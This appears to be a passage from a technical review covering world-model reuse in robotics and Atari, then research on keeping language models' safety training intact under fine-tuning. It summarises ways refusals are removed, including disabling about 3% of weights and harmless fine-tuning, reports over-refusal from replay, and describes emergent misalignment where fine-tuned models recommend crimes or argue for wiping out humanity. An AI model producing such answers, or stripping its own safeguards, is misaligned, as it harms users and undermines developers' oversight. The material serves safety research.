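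Both systems fine-tune the generator itself, so the same weights predict the future and control the robot. Qian and colleagues report that DreamZero transfers substantially better to new tasks and robot bodies than conventional vision-language-action models. This is plausible because a video of a drawer opening looks much the same whichever arm opens it, while the motor commands can be completely different. But the method requires a lot of computation. Dao and colleagues report that DreamZero takes 3 seconds per decision on a data-centre chip, even with several optimisations, and uses 45.9 gigabytes of memory. A conventional robot policy, π0.5, takes 65 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card.

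### Do the two roles help each other?

Su, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can World and Action Modeling Benefit Each Other under Unified Causal Training?*, tested the joint design with better controls. Their model, OneWM, combines Wan2.2, a 5-billion-parameter video generator, with a new action module, and trains both. The two parts exchange information through attention. Tokens for a future frame can attend to the observed images, earlier future frames, and the actions up to that point. Action tokens can attend only to the observed images and to actions, so the robot can act without generating any video.

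OneWM learns different things from an example depending on how much of the action sequence it receives. In 60% of examples, all the actions start as noise and the model generates them. In another 15%, it receives the real actions and only predicts the frames. In the remaining 25%, it receives the first few actions and generates the rest. The same weights thus learn both p(a | h) and p(o | h, a).

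The team compared OneWM with two models that also predicted video, but without the real actions as input. The table shows success rates on LIBERO-Plus, which alters the cameras, lighting and layout of the LIBERO tasks, and RoboCasa365, which simulates household work.

| What the video part sees | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus | RoboCasa365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No actions | 92.45% | 53.37% | 28.32% |
| Noisy actions only | 92.60% | 52.50% | not reported |
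| Real actions in some examples (OneWM) | 94.95% | 59.27% | 36.68% |

Predicting the results of real actions improved the policy, particularly in altered scenes. The results give less support to the general claim that video-based policies transfer better. On LIBERO-Plus, Su and colleagues list scores of 53.6% for π0, which has a vision-language backbone, and 49.7% for Fast-WAM, another world-action model. The comparison is loose because the models' training differed in many ways, but starting from a video generator doesn't guarantee better transfer.

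Learning to act also improved OneWM's predictions a little. Compared with a model of the same design that only predicted video, its images were closer to the real ones on all three benchmarks, by 0.5 to 0.6 decibels, or roughly 11% to 13% less squared error. On LIBERO, though, one measure of overall image realism got slightly worse. Su and colleagues also cite a contrary result from Cosmos 3, a large NVIDIA model, where training on actions slightly reduced the quality of generated video. Cosmos 3 lets information flow in both directions between frames and actions, which might explain the difference.

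A model can still predict well but act poorly. When OneWM received real actions more often, so that only 30% of examples started from pure noise, its success on LIBERO-Plus fell from 59.27% to 38.01%, while its image predictions there remained almost as accurate. A developer who monitored only the quality of the predicted video would have missed this drop in success.

Reusing OneWM's world model elsewhere would be awkward. The video part receives actions as features that the action module computes, so it can't predict the result of an action without that module. A robot with different controls would need a new action module, and the developer would have to check that the video part still responded to it correctly.

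### Updating both parts from experience

Developers who keep training a robot after its initial training have to decide whether to keep updating its video generator too. Qian and colleagues studied this with a model in which a video generator predicts the coming frames and a separate module, the actor, turns the generator's internal features into movements. Training was severely unstable when they simply updated both parts together. Each update to the generator shifted its features, and the actor soon stopped working because it had been trained on the old ones.

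Their solution uses a frozen copy of the original generator as an anchor. They penalise the new generator when its features drift away from the copy's, using a KL divergence between two normal distributions. For a single feature whose spread σ is the same in both, the penalty is

½ · ((z − z_old) / σ)²

where z is the new value and z_old is the frozen copy's value for the same images. If a feature normally varies by 0.1, moving it by 0.2 costs 2. If it normally varies by 1, the same move costs only 0.02. The penalty thus holds steady features tightly in place and lets variable ones move. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that it also limits how much the generator can learn.

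The generator trains on recordings of successful attempts. The actor receives a reward when the real frames match the ones the generator produced. The table shows success rates on a set of short tasks and a longer plant-watering task.

| What trains | LIBERO-Object | Water Plants |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 68% | 19% |
| Actor only | 78% | 18% |
| Actor and generator | 82% | 22% |

Qian and colleagues conclude that long tasks require training both the actor and the generator, but the evidence is weak. Differences of 3 or 4 points could easily be chance unless the team ran many hundreds of trials. The actor-only method also used a different reward. In a separate comparison of actor rewards, a reward for matching the imagined frames pixel by pixel gave 21% on the watering task, so most of the small gain may come from the reward rather than from updating the generator.

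That comparison also tested frozen encoders in a new role, measuring the match between real and imagined frames. The success rate was 16% with DINOv2 features and 17% with V-JEPA 2 features, slightly below the untrained system's 19%. These differences are small too, but they suggest that an encoder that works well for planning towards a goal image may not be suitable for judging whether a robot carried out a plan.

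The updated generator would also be hard to reuse as a world model. It predicts what comes next from past frames and doesn't take an action as input, so another system couldn't use it to compare two possible movements. After the updates, it also predicted recovery from a failed grasp more often. That helps this actor, which follows the predicted recovery, but the predictions might be too optimistic for a planner that needs to estimate how likely a grasp is to fail.

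### Freezing the world model in Pong

Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, ran the most direct test of freezing. They reproduced five agents that learn by repeatedly playing the real game, updating a world model on the recordings, and training the policy on games that the world model generates. In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and the first player to 21 points wins. The score is the agent's points minus its opponent's, so it runs from −21 to 21.

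The researchers trained each agent for 1.5 times as long as normal. In some runs, they froze the world model partway through while the agent went on playing, recording and training its policy. In a separate experiment, they froze the final world model of a normally trained agent and trained a new policy inside it. All the scores below come from the real game.

| Agent | Never frozen | Frozen at 0.5 | Frozen at 0.75 | Frozen at 1.0 | New policy in the final frozen model |
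|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 1.0 | −19.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 20.8 | 16.2 | 14.5 | 11.4 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 21.0 | 19.2 | 7.4 | 8.8 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 14.8 | 20.5 | 18.2 | 18.9 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 20.4 | −7.2 | 11.6 | 20.0 | −21.0 |

The freezing columns give the time of the freeze as a multiple of the normal training length. Lu and colleagues suspected that these world models work only because they keep adapting to the policy's latest experience. If so, freezing should hurt performance, especially when done early. With a frozen world model, DreamerV3 collapsed, DIAMOND and TWISTER got worse, and Simulus did slightly better. STORM lost almost nothing when the freeze came at the end of normal training. Contrary to the prediction, DIAMOND and TWISTER did better with the earliest freeze than with later ones. Each agent had only one training run, so some of these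 differences are probably noise.

The last column is much more consistent. Every new policy did far worse than the agent that had supplied its world model, by at least 29 points in four of the five cases. The clearest example is STORM, whose existing policy still scored 20.0 after training with a frozen world model, while a new policy trained in a frozen model lost every point. Continual updating therefore explains only part of the gap between these strong agents and their weak world models.

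This may also be partly because each policy and its world model had adapted to each other. When an agent's own policy controlled the game inside its world model, the generated frames looked consistent. With a controller trained separately on the real game, the ball disappeared, changed direction for no reason, or bounced in empty space, and in STORM the paddle didn't respond properly to the controls. An experienced policy mostly stays in situations that its world model has learned well, but a new one plays badly at first, gets into other situations, and learns from whatever the model generates there.

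The problem extends beyond Pong. Across 26 Atari games, new policies did worse than the original agents in 23 games for DreamerV3, 22 each for TWISTER and Simulus, and all 26 for STORM. Lu and colleagues left out DIAMOND because the test would have taken too long.

### Why the ball disappears

The ball matters more than anything else in Pong, but it takes up very little of the screen. Suppose it covers 4 pixels of a 64 by 64 image. Those pixels make up about 0.1% of the total, so a model that erases the ball barely increases its average error. Lu and colleagues added a second loss that measures the error on the ball's pixels alone:

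loss = usual loss + λ · (average squared error on the ball)

The researchers trained world models with and without this term on the same recorded games, then trained a new policy in each frozen model. The extra term raised the average score by 6 to 12 points for four of the five designs and made no difference to STORM, whose main fault was its response to the controls. Even the best average, from DIAMOND with λ = 0.01, was only −1.0, up from −9.6 without the term. Setting λ to 0.1 instead lowered DIAMOND's score to −18.7. The researchers chose λ using these same scores, which exaggerates the benefit.

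The results also depended on which agent recorded the training games. Without the extra term, a Simulus world model led to an average score of −16.8 when trained on the DIAMOND agent's games and 1.0 when trained on the STORM agent's games. The DIAMOND world model, however, did worse with the STORM agent's games. So a developer can't tell from a strong agent's score whether its recordings will produce a reusable world model.

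The Pong results show that an agent's success is poor evidence that its world model will work for other agents. They don't show that large video models will fail in the same way, because the models tested are small, with about 10 to 220 million parameters, and Pong depends on one tiny object. V-JEPA 2-AC helped robots in new labs, and its recordings came from people operating the arm, so it had no policy to adapt to.

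### What another system can reuse

Developers can avoid some of these problems by reusing a world model's features and ignoring its predictions. Dao and colleagues ran a frozen world model once over the images in a robot dataset and stored its features. They then trained a small policy with 0.8 billion parameters on the same data, with an extra term that rewards agreement with the stored features:

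loss = action loss + 0.5 · (1 − cos(policy's features, stored features))

A small trainable network converts the policy's features to the right size, and the cosine then compares only the direction of the two sets of features. The world model receives only the recorded images, so the new policy can't expose it to unfamiliar situations. After training, the developer discards the world model and the small network, so the finished policy still runs in its original 32 milliseconds.

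This raised average success on LIBERO from 95.3% to 97.9%. In 30 trials per task on real robots, success rose from 83.3% to 93.3% for moving fruit, from 46.7% to 60.0% for moving eggs, and from 40.0% to 46.7% for a task with two arms. Features from V-JEPA 2-AC and Fast-WAM also raised success on LIBERO, by 1.2 and 1.6 points. The largest gain came from the part of Cosmos 3 that interprets images and text, not the part that generates video. Dao and colleagues didn't compare it with an ordinary vision-language model, so the benefit may come from learning from a larger network rather than from anything specific to predicting the future.

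A frozen encoder is the easiest component to reuse because its features stay the same for a given image, and different developers can attach predictors, heads or language models to it. However, planning with it is slow, and anything attached to it lacks the information its features leave out. Freezing a general video predictor and adding action blocks provides a second shared component, but on the simple tasks tested so far this lowered success rates by up to 10 points and was hardly better than training from scratch. A joint video-action model may give a better robot policy, but developers mostly have to reuse it whole, take on its running costs, and retest both its video prediction and its robot control after any further training.

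Before reusing a predictor that was trained alongside a policy, anyone can repeat Lu and colleagues' test by training a new policy inside the predictor and trying that policy in the real environment. On one consumer graphics card, this took about two and a half hours per Atari game for DreamerV3 and at least 260 hours for DIAMOND.

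## Freezing the parameters thought to carry safety training

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but fine-tuning on harmless data can undo much of that training. One precaution is to find the parameters that refusal depends on, freeze them and fine-tune the rest. In early tests, freezing whole layers preserved most refusals, but freezing individual weights preserved hardly any. Newer experiments suggest that a model can stop refusing even though its internal signs of refusal survive, because fine-tuning strengthens a competing tendency to answer. Training on a small number of safety examples, during fine-tuning or afterwards, seems to protect refusals more reliably than freezing does.

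### Finding the parameters

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, scored individual weights, which they call neurons, in Llama-2 chat models. They collected refusals that the model had written and calculated for each weight w

importance = average of |w · ∂L/∂w|

where L is the loss on a refusal. The product estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. A weight of 0.5 with a slope of 0.2 scores 0.1, ten times as much as a weight of 0.01 with a slope of 1.

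A weight with a high score may not be specific to safety, because refusing a request also requires understanding it and writing a grammatical reply. Wei's team therefore scored the weights on ordinary instructions too, and excluded those that mattered for both. Disabling the remaining weights, about 3% of the model, stopped the model from refusing most harmful requests but left most of its general ability intact.

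Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, looked for whole layers instead. They put every request into the same template, so the last token was always the same and its activations differed only because of what the layers had drawn from the rest of the prompt. They measured the angle between these activations for two harmless requests, and for a harmless and a harmful request. The two angles were nearly equal in the first few layers, but in the middle layers the angle for the harmless and harmful pair became clearly larger. Models that had not yet had safety training showed no such gap.

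To find the exact boundaries, Li and colleagues slightly strengthened or weakened a range of layers, then counted the model's refusals on 721 harmless but dangerous-sounding questions, such as how to kill a computer process. Llama-2-7B normally refused 169, but it refused 268 when the weights of layers 7 to 14 were increased by 15%. Adding layer 6 raised this to 297, but adding layer 5 as well lowered it to 189, so they chose layers 6 to 14.

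Both methods find parameters that matter for refusal in the model as it is now, which doesn't guarantee that freezing them will preserve it.

### Two early tests of freezing

Wei and colleagues froze the weights with the highest safety scores and fine-tuned the rest of Llama-2-7B on harmless instructions. The model answered no harmful requests before fine-tuning, and the table shows the share it answered afterward.

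| Share of all weights frozen | 10 training examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing helped noticeably only with ten fine-tuning examples. The researchers counted it as effective only when they froze more than half of the model's weights, far more than the 3% they had identified as specific to safety. Even then, the model answered almost a quarter of the harmful requests.

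Wei's team suspects that fine-tuning creates new routes around the frozen weights. Suppose a model refuses when a refusal score r is higher than a compliance score c, and a certain request gives r = 3 and c = 1. Freezing everything that computes r keeps it at 3, but if training on helpful answers raises c to 4, the model answers the request.

Li and colleagues got much better results by freezing their safety layers. They fine-tuned four models on thousands of harmless conversations in three ways: with the safety layers frozen, with the same proportion of parameters frozen but chosen by Wei's method, and with nothing frozen. The figures are again shares of harmful requests answered.

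| Model | Before | Full fine-tuning | Scattered weights frozen | Safety layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.8% | 44.4% | 43.7% | 9.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.3% | 10.6% | 12.7% | 2.9% |
| Gemma-2B | 3.3% | 18.3% | 17.7% | 5.6% |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.8% | 40.0% | 38.5% | 7.1% |

Freezing other blocks of consecutive layers did not protect refusal, so the choice of layers mattered. The models with frozen safety layers did about as well on a general knowledge test as the fully fine-tuned ones. On new questions like those in the training data, their answers also overlapped with reference answers about as much, though slightly less for Llama-2-7B. This overlap measures only shared wording, so it is weak evidence that they learned the new task equally well.

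Li and colleagues suggest that freezing the scattered weights failed because some of them serve general understanding more than safety. Another, simpler reason may be that the trainable weights next to the frozen ones can still change what each layer computes. Freezing a whole layer prevents that, but the trainable layers around it can still adapt, so it is a little surprising that freezing the middle layers worked so well.

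These results are now mostly of historical interest. The models are small and old, and both groups measured refusal with requests from the same collection. Later researchers have asked whether safety is separate enough from everything else to isolate.

### Does safety have its own subspace?

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested the idea behind several proposed defences that safety training changes a model's weights along a few special directions, which together form a subspace. If fine-tuning damaged safety through changes inside that subspace, a developer could delete that part of the weight change and keep the rest.

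The researchers subtracted a model's weights before alignment training from its weights afterwards, and took the strongest directions of the difference as a candidate subspace. They also built a second candidate from training on safe responses alone. They then measured how much of a later weight change Δ lay inside a candidate:

share inside = ‖PΔ‖² / ‖Δ‖²

Here P keeps only the part of Δ that lies in the subspace. If Δ is 3 units along a safety direction and 4 units along a perpendicular direction, the share is 9/25, or 36%.

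They fine-tuned the models on maths problems and, separately, on harmful answers. If the subspace were specific to safety, the two weight updates should have overlapped with it by different amounts. But both had about the same share inside it, and this share was no larger than for randomly chosen directions. However, keeping only the part of the maths update inside the subspace gave better maths results than keeping an equally large part along random directions, and doing the same with the harmful update gave more harmful answers. Changes within the subspace seem to have a large effect on whatever the model is learning.

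Ponkshe and colleagues also fine-tuned on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful answers, then deleted the part of the weight change inside the candidate subspace. This reduced both harmfulness and maths ability. Deleting random directions instead reduced harmfulness by about as much and maths ability by less. When they directly compared the weight changes from useful, harmful and safety training, the harmful and safety changes were never the most similar pair. These patterns held in five Llama and Qwen models.

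This is strong evidence against protecting safety with a simple linear filter, but weaker evidence about freezing. Ponkshe's team deleted parts of a weight change after training had finished, whereas freezing applies during training, when the other weights can adjust. Those adjustments could help preserve the new skill, but they could also weaken refusal in another way. The experiments also don't rule out a partial separation between safety and general ability. Wei and colleagues found that the weights important for each overlapped less in the feedforward layers than in the attention layers.

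### Sensitive directions that move

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that fine-tuning could drift into the directions that carry safety training, even if a developer could identify those directions and the first steps avoided them completely.

Their argument uses curvature, which measures how sharply the model's behaviour changes as its parameters move in a given direction. For small changes, the damage to refusal is roughly

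damage ≈ ½ Σⱼ λⱼ dⱼ²

where dⱼ is how far the parameters have moved in direction j and λⱼ is the curvature in that direction. A move of 0.1 costs 0.5 if the curvature is 100, but only 0.00005 if it is 0.01. If only a few of a model's billions of directions have high curvature, a random update would almost entirely miss them. Harmless fine-tuning should then be safe, but in practice it often isn't.

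A model with two parameters shows how this can happen. Let x help with the new task and y control refusal, with both starting at zero, and let the fine-tuning loss be

L = −x − 0.2xy

At the start, the slope with respect to y is zero, so the first step changes only x. But once x has grown, the slope with respect to y is −0.2x, and training pushes y too. Early in training, x is about t and y about 0.1t², where t is the training time. If the curvature for y is 100, the damage is

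½ · 100 · (0.1t²)² = 0.5t⁴

Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16, from 0.03 at t = 0.5 to 0.5 at t = 1.

Springer and colleagues prove that damage grows at least this fast early in training if three conditions hold. Refusal must depend mainly on a few high-curvature directions, fine-tuning must at first barely move the parameters along those directions, and the curvature of the fine-tuning loss must push the parameters towards them, as the xy term does here. They call the resulting loss of safety inevitable, but that applies only under these conditions. They could not measure the third condition in real models because it takes too much computation, and their experiments don't test whether damage grows with the fourth power of time.

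Freezing y would stop the drift in this example, since y would stay at zero. But the sensitive directions can themselves change. Suppose the refusal score depends on y + x². At x = 0, a tiny change in x has almost no effect, so only y looks important and the developer freezes it. Training then moves x to 0.5, which changes the score by 0.25, and the score is now as sensitive to x as to y. Springer and colleagues similarly think that methods that steer updates away from sensitive directions will fail unless the developer keeps updating the list of directions.

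Springer's team tested part of the theory on two models with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters. For each of seven fine-tuning datasets, they scored how much the weight change overlapped with the directions that were sensitive before fine-tuning. With full fine-tuning, the score mostly distinguished datasets that caused a lot of harm from those that caused little, with one clear exception. Some of the harmful datasets contained bad medical or financial advice, a kind of narrow training that can also cause broader misbehaviour. With low-rank adapters (LoRA), the score did not reliably track harm. The team think the intruder dimensions that LoRA adds may be the reason. The score requires the finished weight change, so a developer has to run the fine-tuning before getting a warning.

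### Refusal lost after 100 harmless examples

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, looked more closely at what changes inside a model that stops refusing. They used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B as released, along with copies of both models that they gave extra safety training on either 256 or about 10,000 examples. They then fine-tuned every version on harmless instructions. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each version answered.

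| Model | Before | 100 examples, full | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, full | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 71.2% | 44.8% |
| Llama, 256 safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 74.8% | 58.8% |
| Llama, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 67.6% | 31.2% |
| Qwen, as released | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% | 57.9% | 9.1% |
| Qwen, 256 safety examples | 0% | 72.4% | 0.1% | 69.4% | 21.2% |
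| Qwen, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 67.5% | 2.5% | 57.6% | 16.7% |

The models that refused everything at the start were not reliably more robust. After full fine-tuning on 100 examples, the Llama version with 256 extra safety examples answered more harmful requests than the version without them. Safety training that instead used pairs of preferred and rejected answers gave similar results, with the share of harmful requests answered rising from 0% to 67%.

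LoRA preserved refusal behavior well with 100 training examples but much less with 5,000. Training toward flat regions of the loss also helped, though usually less.

An older explanation is that a few unusual training examples push the weights in directions that conflict with safety. Guo and colleagues tested this by using two methods to select the 100 examples that conflicted least with safety. With one method, the Llama models answered 53% to 55% of harmful requests, compared with 63% to 83% after training on random examples. With the other, they answered 62% to 71%. Careful selection can reduce the damage, but the models still answered most harmful requests.

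Guo's team emphasise that general ability fell much less than refusal. This is clearer for Qwen, which lost 3 to 5 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Llama lost 14 to 16 points, even though training on 100 examples took only 25 steps. Guessing scores about 25% on MMLU, so Llama lost roughly a third of the released model's advantage over guessing. A careful developer might not train a model this harshly.

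### The routing account

Guo and colleagues propose that to refuse a request, a model must first represent it as harmful and then turn that representation into a refusal. They call the second step routing. In their view, pretraining already teaches the model to represent harmful content, and safety training mainly teaches the routing. Harmless fine-tuning disrupts the routing but leaves the representations largely intact.

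Their first piece of evidence is curvature, meaning how sensitive the model's refusals were to changes in each layer's weights, measured along the most sensitive direction in each matrix. After training on 100 harmless examples, this curvature fell further in the middle layers but increased 11.2-fold in a feedforward matrix of the last layer. In a separate model trained on science questions, the curvature for correct answers increased only 1.2-fold in the same place. By the formula for damage above, an 11.2-fold increase means a weight change 30% as large would do the same harm.

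The direction of causation is less clear. The researchers calculated curvature from the slopes of log p, where p is the probability of a refusal. For a single token, the slope with respect to its own score is 1 − p. If p falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the squared slope rises from 0.01 to 0.25, so curvature can increase just because the model has become less likely to refuse. This effect doesn't explain why curvature rose at the end of the network but fell in the middle, so where the curvature changed is better evidence for the routing account than how much it changed.

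To look for surviving signs of refusal, Guo's team converted the activations at each layer into scores for possible next words, using the model's own output matrix. They then calculated

margin = highest score for a refusal word − highest score for a compliance word

In the safety-trained model, the margin became positive in the late layers. After harmless fine-tuning, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and higher, so the margin never became positive. This is much like the example in which the refusal score stays frozen at 3 while the compliance score rises to 4.

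### The activation-patching test

Finding a refusal signal doesn't show which layers cause the model to ignore it. Guo and colleagues therefore used activation patching, in which researchers copy activations from one model into another while both process the same request. They took the activations of the safety-trained model at one layer, inserted them into the fine-tuned model just before it produced its first word, and measured

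effect = (margin after patching − fine-tuned margin) / (safety-trained margin − fine-tuned margin)

An effect of 1 means the patch fully restored the tendency to refuse. The effect grew with depth and reached 96.9% at the last layer. Copying activations in the other direction made the safety-trained model favour compliance.

The researchers conclude that the last layer is the main cause of the change, but the 96.9% figure is weaker evidence for this than it looks. After the last layer, the model only rescales the activations and multiplies them by the output matrix to choose its first word. Replacing the last layer's output therefore replaces nearly everything that determines that word, so the effect would be close to 100% wherever the damage had occurred. The gradual rise across earlier layers is more informative because it suggests that much of the difference builds up late in the network.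 A better test would replace the weights of one layer at a time and leave its input unchanged.

### Why a few safety examples restore refusal

After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, training on ten safety examples brought the share of harmful requests answered back to 0%. After fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Restoring refusal should take much more training if fine-tuning had erased the model's ability to recognise harmful requests. On the routing account, refusal returns quickly because the model only has to relearn how to use representations it already has. The robot model π0 also relearned old tasks quickly, possibly for a similar reason.

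The repair had little effect on most tests of general ability. But after full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, repairing the versions with the most safety training lowered scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, by 11 points for Llama and 13 for Qwen.

Making the model begin its answer with an apology such as "I'm sorry" also reduced the share of harmful requests it answered, without any further training. The share fell from 59.6% to 2.1% for the Llama version with 10,000 safety examples, and from 85.7% to 34.9% for the version with 256. Guo and colleagues argue that the model must already have had knowledge about safety, because a fixed opening adds none.

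Both results fit the routing account, but a model could also reach 0% by refusing too much. An apology may lead to a refusal whether or not the request is harmful, and ten refusals in a row may teach a model to decline almost anything unusual. Guo's team did not test the repaired models on harmless requests that sound dangerous. Giving the same ten examples to a control model without safety training would show how much of the quick recovery depends on what the damaged model had kept.

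### What the routing account means for freezing

The routing account explains how freezing can fail even when a developer correctly freezes the parameters that recognise harm. Those parameters may still produce a refusal signal while the trainable ones produce a stronger signal to comply. The account also suggests freezing the last layers, where Guo and colleagues found the biggest increase in curvature, though they did not try this. Since the compliance score began to rise before the last layer, freezing only the end of the network might not be enough.

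The account is harder to reconcile with the success of Li's team, who froze middle layers and left the last ones trainable. If changes in the last layers are enough to override refusal, their method should have failed. Their fine-tuning may have been gentler, so that the trainable layers changed too little to override the signal from the frozen ones. Fully fine-tuned Llama-3-8B answered 44% of harmful requests in their experiment, compared with 75% for Llama-3.1-8B in Guo's, though the data and tests also differed. Freezing the middle layers, the last layers or both in one model, at several learning rates, would help settle the question.

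### Limiting updates or replaying safety data

A developer can penalise changes to particular weights instead of freezing them. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) compared several methods of this kind with methods that replay old safety data. They trained Llama-2-7B on 10,000 safety examples, half of them harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. They then fine-tuned the model with LoRA on maths, code or film-review data.

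One method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), uses the loss

L = task loss + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢˢᵃᶠᵉ)²

Here θᵢˢᵃᶠᵉ is the value of parameter i after safety training, and Fᵢ estimates how important that parameter is for safety. An Fᵢ of zero leaves the parameter free to change and a very large Fᵢ effectively freezes it, so EWC is a softer version of freezing. Like freezing, it depends on first identifying the parameters that matter for safety.

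Learning without Forgetting (LwF) lets the weights change but penalises shifts in the final activations on the new training data. Dark Experience Replay (DER) stores some safety examples and the safe model's output scores for them, then penalises departures from those scores. When the new training data was maths, DER stored 250 examples, equal to 5% of the number of new examples.

A-GEM also stores safety examples but uses them to correct each training step. If the gradient for the new task is (3, −1) and the gradient for safety is (0, 1), following the first would make safety worse because their second coordinates have opposite signs. A-GEM removes the conflicting part and follows (3, 0). Because it recalculates the safety gradient throughout training, it can adapt as the sensitive directions change, unlike a list made before training.

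| Method | Harmful requests answered after maths training | Maths problems solved | Harmful requests answered after code training | Coding problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 23.8% | 8.7% | 8.5% |
| LwF | 2.7% | 20.4% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 22.6% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
| DER | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.5% | 18.9% |

The methods with stored safety examples protected refusal best and only slightly reduced performance on the new task. EWC preserved too little safety in one case and blocked too much learning in the other. Its poor results are consistent with other evidence that the importance of individual weights poorly predicts what will preserve refusal. LwF did well without storing any safety examples, so keeping a model's outputs or activations stable seems to work better than keeping selected weights stable. LoRA alone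 gives limited protection, since the ordinary fine-tuning also used it. The loss of refusal also depends on the new task. After ordinary fine-tuning on film reviews, the model answered only 6.2% of harmful requests.

Replay may make a model too cautious. Alssum and colleagues trained models on maths data with 10% harmful examples mixed in, then measured how often the models refused harmless requests that seemed harmful. The refusal rate was 1.3% with ordinary fine-tuning, 3.0% with LwF and 14.4% with DER, a replay method. These rates could differ with purely harmless training data. Testing only on harmful requests would not have revealed the increase.

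### Is the trade-off fundamental?

Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, argue that limits on updates cost so much usefulness because they are equally strict for every training example. Their method adjusts the limit to the estimated risk:

L = (1 − β) · task loss + β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

β = β_min + (β_max − β_min) · s

The KL term measures how far the model's outputs have moved from those of a safe reference model, and s is a risk score between 0 and 1. If β can range from 0.1 to 0.9, a batch with s = 0.1 gives β = 0.18, so the model learns mainly from the data, while a batch with s = 0.9 gives β = 0.82, so the model stays close to the reference.

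The risk score comes either from another language model that judges the outputs or from a probe on the activations before the model starts to answer. The probe separated harmful from harmless requests well in every model family tested. It can do so even if safety has no subspace of its own, because the activations for harmful and harmless requests can overlap in almost every direction and still differ clearly along one.

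Goel and colleagues write that their results suggest the trade-off between safety and usefulness is "not fundamental" and comes from training objectives that don't adapt. Their method reduced the share of harmful requests answered from about 97% with ordinary fine-tuning to between 1% and 9%, with competitive performance on useful tasks. But that result comes from training data containing harmful examples, which a risk score can pick out. Guo's models lost their refusals after training on ordinary instructions, which should receive a low risk score, so the limit would be loosest when it was needed. The method would then depend heavily on β_min, the limit that applies even to safe-looking data. Goel's team report that the method preserves safety with harmless data too, but an adaptive limit has fewer signs of risk to respond to there.

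Replay provides better support for the claim that the trade-off can be small. A-GEM kept nearly all refusals after code training and solved as many coding problems as ordinary fine-tuning, though it lost about 2 points on maths. This is compatible with the finding by Ponkshe's team that removing harmful directions makes a model less useful, because they tried to separate two kinds of change after training had mixed them, while replay trains the model on both goals at once. These results don't show how much replay increases unnecessary refusals, which neither the maths nor the coding test would detect.

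No study has compared Li's frozen layers with Alssum's replay on the same model and data, so the size of replay's advantage is uncertain. Freezing requires no safety examples during fine-tuning, which helps a developer who downloads a model without its original safety data. But finding which layers to freeze requires harmful and harmless requests, and Guo's repairs needed only 10 to 50 safety examples, so few developers would have to rely on freezing alone.

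## Broad misbehaviour from a small trained component

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it misbehave on subjects the examples don't cover. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Training a single small adapter can cause it, even when all the original weights are frozen. Some researchers suspect that training small adapters is especially likely to cause it, but the evidence comes mostly from one kind of training data and one family of models.

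Emergent misalignment differs from the loss of refusal after harmless training. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on risky financial advice. The model then gave harmful answers to harmless questions, but its responses to a standard set of harmful requests changed little.

### The original finding

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and the answers never mentioned the security flaws. The model then sometimes recommended crimes or argued for wiping out humanity when asked questions unrelated to code. The effect largely disappeared when the requests explained that the same code was for a security course, so the intent implied by the examples mattered as well as the code.

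Researchers measure the effect by having another language model rate each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment, which roughly means how well the answer fits human values. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that Betley's team had selected those eight because their answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

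### One adapter in one layer

The effect was hard to study in open models. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model trained on the insecure code gave misaligned answers only 6% of the time, and only 67% of its answers were coherent. Low coherence makes the result hard to interpret, because a damaged model can produce alarming answers by accident.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, built cleaner examples of the effect for other researchers to study. They replaced the code in the training data with bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Their models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and 99% of answers were coherent. The effect appeared in three model families, in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters, and with both full fine-tuning and low-rank adapters.

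They then reduced the trained part to a single rank-1 adapter in a model with 14 billion parameters and froze everything else. At rank 1, the adapter's two matrices shrink to two lists of numbers, a and b. For an input x, the adapter adds

change in the layer's output = α · (a · x) · b

The adapter always moves the activations along the same direction b, and the input only determines how far, through the single number a · x. The adapter is far too small to store opinions about crime, medicine and world government, so the later frozen layers must supply nearly all the content of the bad answers.

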